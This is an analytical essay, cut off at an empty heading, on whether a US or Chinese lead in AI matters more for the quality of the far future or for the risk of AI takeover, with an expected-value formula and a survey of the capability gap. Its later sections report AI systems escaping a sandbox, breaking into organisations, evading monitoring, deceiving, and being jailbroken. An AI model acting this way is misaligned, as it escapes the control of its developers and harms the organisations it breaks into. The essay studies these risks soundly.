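# Does It Matter More for the Far Future or for AI Takeover Risk Whether the United States or China Wins the AI Race?

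## Two reasons to care which country leads in AI

Almost every company that builds the most capable AI systems is based in the United States or China. Politicians, executives and researchers often call the rivalry between the two countries a race, and many want one side to win. Winning usually means having the most capable AI when AI becomes powerful enough to remake economies and armies.

People who want a particular country to win give two reasons. One is that the winner could shape the long-run future, and one country would shape it better than the other. The other is that which country wins, or how large its lead is, changes the chance that AI systems with their own goals take over from humans. Both reasons often appear in the same document. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, warns of authoritarian rule and also warns that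 a close race would discourage work on safety.

A person can easily hold one reason without the other. A voter who thinks American and Chinese developers are equally likely to lose control of their systems has no safety reason to prefer either country. She may still care enormously who wins, because she expects the future to go much better under one country's influence if humans keep control. Another voter may think the two futures would be about equally good, or have no idea which would be better. He can still back one country because he thinks its developers are more careful, or that a comfortable lead would give them time to test what they build.

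The two reasons can also favor different countries. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the United States as betting on the most advanced general-purpose AI, while China makes narrower investments in factories and consumer products. Someone who accepts that picture might prefer a future shaped by American values and still think an American win is more dangerous, because American companies are pushing hardest to build the systems that could escape control. If a system did escape, the winner's values would hardly matter, because neither country's people would be in charge.

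### AGI, takeover and the far future

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, from writing software to designing experiments. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. ASI could follow soon after AGI, because AGI could help do the research needed to build it.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them rather than by programming in goals directly, so a system can learn to produce that behaviour while pursuing something else. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligent one it could lead to AI takeover, in which misaligned AI gains lasting control over humanity. Everyone might die in the process, or people might survive with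 no say in what happens to them.

Human takeover is a separate danger, in which one person, a small group or a government uses obedient AI to seize control of the world. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom could refuse an order. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that dependence. Anthropic is concerned about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but a president, a general or the head of an AI company could in principle attempt the same elsewhere. Because a human takeover would leave a few humans in charge, it matters for how good the future would be, not for the risk of AI takeover.

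Longtermists think that the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions made now. They argue that a person's life matters equally whenever it takes place, and that far more people could live in the future than are alive today. If humanity stayed at about eight billion for another million years, and each person lived 80 years, some 100 trillion people would live in that time, or 12,500 for everyone alive now. Settling other planets could make the number much larger. On this view, a small change in how good the future is, or in whether humans keep control of it, outweighs almost anything whose effects end within a generation.

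The argument only works if events this century can make a lasting difference. That depends on lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Someone who rejects longtermism can still accept both reasons for caring who wins, because an AI takeover or a brutal world government would be a catastrophe for people already alive. But if the far future is left out, the difference between an American and a Chinese win matters less, because only its effects over a few decades count.

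### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew a related contrast in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought there was a good chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive this century, and he described two ways to think about what to do. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building such AI too fast or too recklessly, so the focus is on how people build it, and the remedy is coordination, possibly worldwide. The "competition" frame focuses on who builds it, because the government of the country that does so and the people running its leading projects could end up making the crucial decisions about what follows.

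Karnofsky explained the caution frame by ranking the ways the transition might go. He ranked misaligned AI worst, with AI systems expanding through space to pursue their own objectives and pushing humans aside or driving them extinct. He ranked "adversarial technological maturity" slightly better. Humans keep control of their AI in this case, but AIs and "digital people" (minds that run on computers) can copy themselves without limit, so rival countries rush to multiply and expand before the others do, or go to war. A totalitarian regime might then entrench itself permanently across much of the galaxy. Negotiation was second best, with countries agreeing in advance on, say, how many digital people each may create and in which region of space. The best outcome was a world that coordinated well enough to put off every irreversible step while people worked out together what they wanted, an idea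 Karnofsky took from the philosopher Toby Ord.

He did not treat the order as absolute. He noted that if rivalry led to people who deliberately inflict suffering gaining power, the result could be worse than misaligned AI.

Caution overlaps only partly with concern about AI takeover, and competition only partly with concern about the quality of the future. Caution, as Karnofsky described it, covers wars between human coalitions as well as runaway AI. Competition includes the safety question of which governments would understand the risks when the time came to decide. Karnofsky also pointed out that a cautious person might want to move fast now, so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2026, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei argued that companies in democracies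 can slow down only by about as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them.

Karnofsky feared that people would overrate the competition frame for poor reasons. People find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to avoid a disaster caused by sloppy design, and they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a country's AI is also more lucrative and exciting than restraint. Falling behind a frightening rival is easier to picture than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

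These points about psychology do not show that the competition frame is wrong, because people can reach a correct view for bad reasons. But they look like a fairly good forecast of what would attract people. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, no one seemed to have a clear answer.

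Karnofsky gave both frames serious weight and wrote that he was quite uncertain which was more important. He thought much depended on how hard alignment is, the technical problem of building AI that does not end up with harmful goals of its own. People who think alignment is very hard favour caution, while those who think it is easy, or that the whole worry is confused, tend to favour competition because they expect whoever builds advanced AI first to be able to use it effectively.

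Specialists' estimates of the risk from misaligned AI varied too widely to settle the matter for Karnofsky. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents gave less than a 5 per cent chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others gave more than 95 per cent. Karnofsky also considered which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, and he could think of none he felt great about.

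### How far ahead the United States is

A country's lead is how many months its most capable AI is ahead of the other country's. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers estimate three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from six or seven months and adds two, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release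 theirs quickly.

All these figures are backward-looking. A six-month gap means that the best Chinese model scores what the best American model scored six months ago. Whether China will match today's American models in six months depends on how fast Chinese companies progress from here. Companies also release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. An analyst can compare it with the nearest American model above or below, which overstates or understates the gap, or can fit smooth curves to both countries' results, which scaling01 prefers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

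Some of the spread comes from treating open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Chinese companies make the strongest ones. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On cybersecurity tasks alone, Epoch's Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open-weight models may also be becoming a worse stand-in because, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed.

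The choice of test matters at least as much. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of the weight fell on private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot easily train on. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, even counting a Chinese model that its developer had not yet released for download. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so leaked test questions may not explain the whole increase. By 27 November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat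 as models may fall behind*.

The American advantage in computing power is far larger. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that the top American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls on chips, cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the American advantage would be about 11-fold if Washington tightened the controls. The 16-fold and 11-fold estimates come from different studies, so the lower one is not evidence that tighter controls would help China.

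The Institute estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of only about 13 months, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Chinese companies then close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is little evidence for the size of that effect, though Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

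According to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models in this way, while China's commerce ministry denies it and makes the same accusation in return. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could reach nine months because American companies are defending their models better and Washington is restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

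CSIS sees China focusing on widespread use of AI, which the gap in months between the two countries' best models does not measure. China had more than five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States in 2024, but surveys of AI use give conflicting answers about which country is ahead. For anyone weighing a slowdown, the present gap may be the wrong number to look at. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes asking instead what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, because Chinese models get part of their ability from American ones.

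## Separating the two stakes and putting numbers on them

Why it matters which country wins depends on which two futures are being compared. The simplest comparison is between a world in which America builds AGI first and one in which China does, but few real decisions offer that choice. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, one commenter proposed something closer to the choices people face. ("USG" is the United States government.) In both options America builds AGI first, with China either 6 to 12 months or 3 to 6 months behind. The commenter thought even this description was flawed, but it fits the gap that Epoch AI measured far better than a choice of winner does.

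The two comparisons can give different answers. In the commenter's version, America builds AGI first either way, so the size of its lead affects the long-run future only if following closely gives China more influence over that future or lets it overtake America. The lead could still change takeover risk a good deal, because a shorter one leaves less time for safety work.

It is also unclear what winning means. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on gwern.net, grants that America could well reach AGI a year or two before China if it raced, but asks what the plan is after that, since being first achieves little if America stands by while China catches up. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the race has no clear end point. Chinese labs would probably follow an American superintelligence closely, and America might lose its monopoly as it did with the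 atomic bomb. The arithmetic is simplest if a win means only that a country builds AGI first. Whether the winner then dominates the world is a separate uncertainty that belongs in the estimate of how good the future would be.

Comparing an American win with a Chinese one also requires deciding what else changes along with the winner. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that because America is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. Chinese developers would probably also have come under central state control by then, which might reduce racing among them. These are circumstances likely to accompany a Chinese win, and they aren't evidence about whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones. To learn whether the winner's nationality matters in itself, one should compare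 leads of the same size, such as six months for either country. The narrow lead and everything else that would come with a Chinese win should be included when the question is how worried to be on hearing that China had won.

### Who "America" and "China" would be

A particular government, company or person controls an AI system, rather than a country as a whole. In *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who grew up in Hong Kong and lives in Britain wanted models comparing an American and a Chinese win to include which American party and which Chinese faction would be in power as AI took off, and which companies could influence development. The commenter thought the Chinese faction mattered less because power in China is so concentrated. It would also matter whether the AI obeyed a constitution or a few individuals,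 who might rule for a very long time if medicine kept them alive. The winner might still lose power eventually. The commenter noted that a system with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 of them.

People also disagree about how far to judge each country by its current leaders. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, warned against confusing the current American government with the American state, since governments there change often. The post's author replied that American foreign policy changes less between administrations than one might expect. Another commenter would rather take a chance on the heads of AI companies than on the CCP. The author doubted that company heads would stay in charge, and expected the US government to take over superintelligence, as it would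 have taken over the first nuclear bomb if private companies had been close to building it.

We can compare an American win with a Chinese one without settling these disputes, by averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a voter thinks an American win without AI takeover has a 75 per cent chance of leaving an accountable government in charge, a future she rates at 1.2, and a 25 per cent chance of letting a small group seize power, which she rates at 0.4. Her average for such a win is 1. If her average for a Chinese win is 0.8, she prefers an American win. But she would prefer the average Chinese-led future to rule by the small American group, which she rates half as high.

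### Deriving the formula

The comparison needs four inputs:

- p_U is the chance of AI takeover if America wins.
- p_C is the chance of AI takeover if China wins.
- v is the value of a Chinese-led future in which no AI takeover happens. The scale gives an American-led future a value of 1 and a future with nothing good or bad in it a value of 0.
- a is the value, on the same scale, of a future run by misaligned AI.

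The value of v can be above 1. One commenter on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* was torn but thought a CCP-dominated future might be slightly preferable. Someone who agrees would enter, say, 1.1.

Besides the character of the two governments, v reflects everything that could happen short of AI takeover, including a war between the two countries, a human takeover in either of them, and the winner never dominating. If someone rates a world dominated by China at 0.6 and every other outcome at 1, and gives China an even chance of dominating after it wins, v is 0.8.

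An American win leads to a future worth 1 with probability 1 − p_U, and to a future worth a with probability p_U. Its expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by how likely they are, is therefore (1 − p_U) + p_U × a. A Chinese win has an expected value of (1 − p_C) × v + p_C × a. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives the difference, D:

D = (1 − p_C)(1 − v) + (p_C − p_U)(1 − a)

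The first part, the future-quality stake, is how much less valuable a Chinese-led future would be than an American-led one, multiplied by the chance that humans keep control after a Chinese win. The second part, the takeover stake, is the extra risk of takeover from a Chinese win, multiplied by the value that a takeover would destroy. If D is positive, an American win is better overall.

The total is right, but there is another equally good way to divide it:

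D = (1 − p_U)(1 − v) + (p_C − p_U)(v − a)

For example, let p_U be 0.30, p_C be 0.40, v be 0.8 and a be 0. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. An American win is then worth 0.70 and a Chinese win is worth 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, so D is 0.22.

The size of each stake depends on which difference between an American and a Chinese win is counted first. If the takeover risk rises first, the value falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and putting China in charge of the future then lowers it to 0.48. The takeover stake is therefore 0.10 and the future-quality stake is 0.12. If China is put in charge first, the future-quality stake is 0.14, because there is still a 70 per cent chance that humans keep control and the quality of their future matters. The takeover stake is then only 0.08, because the future that a takeover would destroy is already a worse one.

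There is no good reason to prefer either order, so the fair thing to do is average them. Game theorists use the same rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Writing mean p for the average of p_U and p_C, the two stakes become:

Future-quality stake = (1 − mean p)(1 − v)

Takeover stake = (p_C − p_U)((1 + v)/2 − a)

In the example, the future-quality stake is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 and the takeover stake is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, which are 59 per cent and 41 per cent of D. This is close to a published guess of three-fifths and two-fifths, but the example's inputs are made up, so the match is not evidence for either split.

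The average works for comparing the two stakes, but not for estimating the effect of changing one thing. If China were going to win and its developers could reduce their takeover risk from 0.40 to 0.30, the gain would be 0.08, because the 0.10 reduction is weighted by the value of a Chinese-led future.

When a is 0, the two stakes can be compared by the proportional cuts a Chinese win causes. In the example, it cuts the chance that humans keep control from 70 to 60 per cent, or by one-seventh, and the value of the future by one-fifth, so the future-quality stake is larger. The stakes would be equal if v were six-sevenths, or about 0.86, because both cuts would then be one-seventh.

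### Trying other inputs

The table shows what happens to the first example when the inputs change. In every row a is 0.

| p_U | p_C | v | D | Future-quality stake | Takeover stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.0325 | 0.0975 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.04 | −0.065 | 0.105 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.145 | −0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

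Raising v from 0.8 to 0.95 makes takeover the larger stake, at 75 per cent against 25 per cent for future quality. The two stakes are equal when v is 0.86, and probably no one knows v well enough to be sure whether it is above or below that. Two people could agree about nearly everything, including that the future would be somewhat better under American leadership, and still disagree about which stake is larger.

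Someone with a much lower v will not have this problem. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* expects life under the CCP to be fairly good for most people, but expects a less liberal society to make less moral progress and so miss most of the value the future could have. If that means a v of 0.1, future quality makes up 91 per cent of D, even with a 10-point difference in takeover risk. The paper also expects a Chinese lead to make misalignment more likely, so both stakes favour America.

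With v at 1.1, the voter thinks the future would be better under Chinese leadership but still slightly prefers an American win because of the takeover risk. She would prefer a Chinese win only if she put v above about 1.17.

The reasons also conflict if Chinese developers are less likely to lose control. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that a party so preoccupied with holding on to power would see a superintelligence it could not control as a threat, and might be more willing to stop one. If that lowers p_C to 0.25, the takeover stake turns negative, so takeover risk becomes a reason to prefer a Chinese win. Percentages are no longer useful here, since the future-quality stake alone is 145 per cent of D. An American win is still better in the table, but only while v is below about 0.93. With v at 0.95, close to the paper's view that a Chinese win would not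 be much worse, D is −0.0125 and a Chinese win is marginally better.

The last row uses a pessimist's takeover risks, 95 per cent after an American win and 96 per cent after a Chinese one. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* wrote that if alignment is impossible, it does not matter which country builds the AI that kills everyone. At these risks the winner still matters a little, because in the few cases where humans keep control, they would care who was in charge. But D is only 0.018, and lowering the takeover risk after an American win by two percentage points would add more than that, 0.02. A pessimist should therefore care much more about lowering the risk for both countries than about who wins. The two stakes happen to be equal in this row because the chance of keeping control (4 per cent instead of 5) and the value of the future are both one-fifth lower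 after a Chinese win.

All of these rows use a = 0, which treats a future run by misaligned AI as worth nothing. A higher value of a would shrink the takeover stake and leave the future-quality stake unchanged.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as any of the inputs. Suppose that half of the 10-point difference in takeover risk in the first row comes from the assumption that a Chinese lead would be narrow, not from Chinese developers themselves. Comparing leads of equal size then lowers p_C to 0.35 and D to 0.18. The takeover stake halves to 0.045, and future quality accounts for 75 per cent of the total instead of 59.

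Takeover risk can matter more than the quality of the future when the choice is between a long American lead and a short one. The formula works for any pair of options, so the long lead can replace an American win in it and the short lead can replace a Chinese win. If the shorter lead raises takeover risk from 0.30 to 0.32 and lowers the value of a future under human control from 1 to 0.99, D is about 0.027, and takeover risk accounts for 74 per cent of it. The drop to 0.99 is roughly what a five-percentage-point rise in the chance of a Chinese win would cause if a Chinese-led future is worth 0.8. Someone can therefore consistently hold, without changing their opinion of the CCP, that an American win matters mainly for the quality of the future and that a few extra months of lead matter mainly for reducing takeover risk.

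### What an expected value leaves out

An expected value is a sum of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and some things people care about, such as rights, do not fit fully into one. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* takes a fairly utilitarian view, judging futures by how well people's lives go, and says that valuing democracy or human rights for their own sake would make a CCP-led future look considerably worse. A voter who values them that way can enter a lower v. But many people think of rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the benefits. They might object to a developer in either country taking a 30 per cent risk with the lives of people who never agreed to it, and changing v would not account for that objection.

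The formula also leaves out who gets to decide. Most people live in neither country. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* cites a Gallup poll in which both powers had negative net approval around the world, and infers that most people would be uncomfortable with either winning. The poll is only weak evidence about AI, since people can dislike a government for reasons unrelated to AI. But someone who thinks it unfair for one country to decide everyone's future could reject both options, however large D is.

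The sum also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. It treats a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 1, and otherwise nothing, as equal to a certain future worth 0.7. Many people would prefer the certain one. A common way to model their caution is to take the square root of each outcome's value before averaging, so that the step from 0 to 0.8 counts for far more than the step from 0.8 to 1. In the first example, this changes the split from 59 per cent future quality and 41 per cent takeover to 42 per cent future quality and 58 per cent takeover, even though the voter's beliefs are the same.

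Caution does not always make takeover risk more important. A v of 0.8 could describe a future certain to be a bit worse than an American-led one. It could also describe a 90 per cent chance of a future just as good and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the American-led future is good. Both have the same expected value, but a cautious person would fear the second much more and so give more weight to who wins.

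## Estimating how a national lead changes the risk of AI takeover

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can estimate p_U and p_C from past cases, and specialists disagree widely about the overall risk. The difference between the two probabilities is somewhat easier to think about because it depends partly on things people can observe now, such as how developers test their systems and whether leading companies use their extra time to be careful.

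### Time to work on safety

A lead gives American developers time to stop and study a system that worries them, without needing China's agreement. A company also has more reason to accept a pause if the lead is long enough for real research than if a rival would force it to resume work after a few weeks.

How much a longer lead lowers takeover risk depends on how long it takes to make a powerful system safe, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that three months of extra work would be enough, a 10 per cent chance that it would take between three and nine months, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take longer. Suppose also that AI takes over whenever developers stop safety work too early. Developers then face a 40 per cent risk if they use all of a three-month lead for safety work, and a 30 per cent risk if they use all of a nine-month lead. The extra six months helps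 only if the work takes between three and nine months. If there is only a one-in-five chance that developers would use the extra time, it lowers the risk by two percentage points instead of ten.

A longer lead therefore matters little to someone who thinks safety work takes either very little effort or a very long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, argues that safety work would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, American companies could do that work with almost no lead.

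In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to solve alignment. That is far more time than a country could get from a lead of six or even 12 months. His group's plan relies on an international deal, including what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

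Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, falls between these views. He thinks a developer that spent about 5 per cent more than its short-term commercial interest justified would have a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, though he still puts the risk at perhaps 50 per cent. A company hardly needs a lead to spend that much extra. A lead would matter more for getting the risk well below 50 per cent, which presumably requires much more spending.

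A single company cannot pause for the whole of its country's lead without being overtaken by a domestic rival. In a November 2026 passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that stopped for nine months would therefore lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. To use the whole national lead, the American companies would have to stop together, or their government would have to make them.

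But slowing down may use up less of the lead than it seems to. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distilling American models, they learn from methods that American companies have already shown to work. Suppose this gives them six months of progress. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate AI research would shrink America's lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

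Delaying only the public release of AI systems gives up less than slowing their development, but it also does less to prevent a takeover. A company can keep making its systems more capable in-house, and a misaligned system could escape before it is released. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Delaying a release gives developers time to test the finished model but doesn't delay the development of the next one.

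### Telling a close race from a Chinese win

A small lead could also make developers less careful with the time they have. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Governments might put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

This argument is about how close the race is, and would apply equally if China were slightly ahead. A Chinese win would probably be narrow, so people could easily blame China for haste that the close race caused.

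It isn't clear how much of the pressure to race comes from abroad. Even without Chinese competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers and researchers. A close Chinese rival could make things worse by leading the US government to subsidise American companies and speed up the construction of data centres and power lines. The government might also force the companies to pool their work, which would speed up progress but might reduce racing among them.

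Trying to escape a close race by going faster can speed up the whole field. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but defends a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good safety practices push its competitors to adopt them. He says this works best for the company in front. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that speeding up the field to gain this influence is a bad trade if even the best company's safety work is far from adequate, especially since a company can set a good example from second place.

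The same trade-off exists between countries. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, they will also speed up when American companies do. Their faster progress then looks like a reason for the United States to speed up again.

### How carefully each country's developers work

Most published comparisons of safety practice favour American companies. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common jailbreak to get round models' safeguards. R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic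 adds that an assessment published in April 2026 found a similar pattern in Kimi K2.5, a newer Chinese model, for requests about CBRN weapons.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so both could be biased. But it would take a lot of bias to produce results of 94 per cent against 8 for models with equal safeguards, so the difference in safeguards is probably real.

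CAISI's test provides little evidence about takeover risk. A model that helps someone make a weapon is doing what a human asked, whereas a takeover requires a misaligned system. A perfectly obedient model would score very badly on the test but pose no takeover risk of its own. A misaligned model could refuse every malicious request to gain its developers' trust.

The test is still slightly informative. Teaching a model to refuse is one of the easier things safety teams do, so a company that neglects it or can't make it work is probably not doing well on harder problems. The number of published evaluations is weaker evidence, since a company can run tests without publishing the results.

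Tests of deception are more relevant, because a system planning a takeover would have to hide its intentions. There is little sign so far that training Chinese models to follow the official line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests has made them better liars in general. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5 per cent. The only two American models, both from OpenAI, had rates of about 47 and 59 per cent. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, the American models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived more skilfully than any of the Chinese models.

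These results don't show that Chinese models are safer either, because OpenAI's open models are not the best American models and the models that played LieCraft are now old. Other researchers found that DeepSeek's model often included politically sensitive material in its internal reasoning but omitted or rephrased it in its answer. That looks more like censorship than scheming, but it means the answer alone is a poor guide to the model's reasoning.

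The most direct evidence about losing control of AI comes from American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. Nine days later Anthropic said a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude broke into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents involving Meta's and Google's models, both during cybersecurity tests. In each case a system went beyond the limits its developers had meant to set, though none of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world.

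Chinese models are less capable and so may be less able to break out. Chinese companies may also be worse at noticing break-ins, or less willing to announce them. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Chinese developers have better control of their systems.

China probably also has fewer people working on AI misalignment. Most of the research on it has come from the West, partly because the West leads in AI generally. Anthropic says more researchers in Chinese companies and policy circles now worry about safety, but the companies' practices have not caught up. If China took the lead, it would probably have more safety researchers than it does today, so the present gap may overstate the difference that matters for p_C.

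### Which government would stop a dangerous project

Good safety teams matter less if a government is prepared to intervene. A government might at some point have to close or seize a profitable, popular project to protect everyone, and it is far from obvious that the US government would be more willing to do this than the Chinese government.

The case for Beijing is that the CCP would see an uncontrollable superintelligence as a threat to its own power. This argument draws on a podcast interview with Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system. The party also seems to have placed, or to be planning to place, officials in government agencies and private companies to watch for such a system. If this is right, people who think the CCP is obsessed with power have more reason to trust it to stop a runaway project, though less reason to trust it with a system that obeys.

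China has already put other goals ahead of faster AI progress. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington now allows it to buy, to support its own chip industry. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, which makes the technology less profitable for employers. Private investment in Chinese AI was 12.4 billion dollars in 2025, compared with 285.9 billion in the United States. Even with another 56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government funding, the Chinese total is only about a quarter of American private investment.

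None of this was done for safety, though it suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress when something else matters more. But it could also mean that Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence soon, in which case they may not recognise it in time. The party could also decide that AI is an excellent tool for enforcing loyalty, which would be a reason to press on.

The main reply to Shih's argument is that officials in authoritarian systems hide bad news. An official who found a dangerous flaw in an important project might ignore it or order a superficial fix to avoid becoming known as a troublemaker. The Soviet nuclear disaster at Chernobyl is a precedent, and China has punished people for speaking publicly about real problems.

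Both sides could be right. For a government to stop a dangerous project, someone has to notice the problem, the warning has to reach a person with the power to act, and that person has to act in time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone notices in either country. In China the warning then has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the leadership, which has an 80 per cent chance of acting on it. In America the warning has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the leadership, which has a 40 per cent chance of acting on it. Either government then stops the project 16 per cent of the time. When someone has noticed the problem but the project still goes ahead, the usual reason is that American leaders didn't act or that Chinese leaders never got the warning. A more determined leadership is therefore not enough to make China safer.

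The American government may hesitate too long before restraining AI. Polls find that Americans are sceptical of AI, which ought to encourage politicians to act, but politicians in both parties also want to beat China. They may feel able to intervene only after a public outcry. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, the government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about misalignment. If something similar happened in reality, a capable system might already have escaped by then, and the American and Chinese governments might be unable to stop it.

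### Who would find out about a problem

In the United States, problems with AI can become public in several ways. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, and that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Courts, voters and non-profit groups can also put pressure on companies.

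Outside researchers have also been able to look inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let AI agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees.

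A worried engineer in China would have fewer options. She could report a problem privately to the party, but if it ignored her, going public would be dangerous. People who expect Chinese AI development to be more secretive often cite the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19.

However, American openness might not last. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and it might well build superintelligence in secret if the government took over development. Meanwhile, researchers anywhere can study China's open-weight models closely, but anyone can also remove their safeguards.

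Central control might reduce racing among Chinese developers, but it also means that no court, newspaper or rival party could easily stop a dangerous project the leadership wanted to continue.

### Whether companies spend their leads on safety

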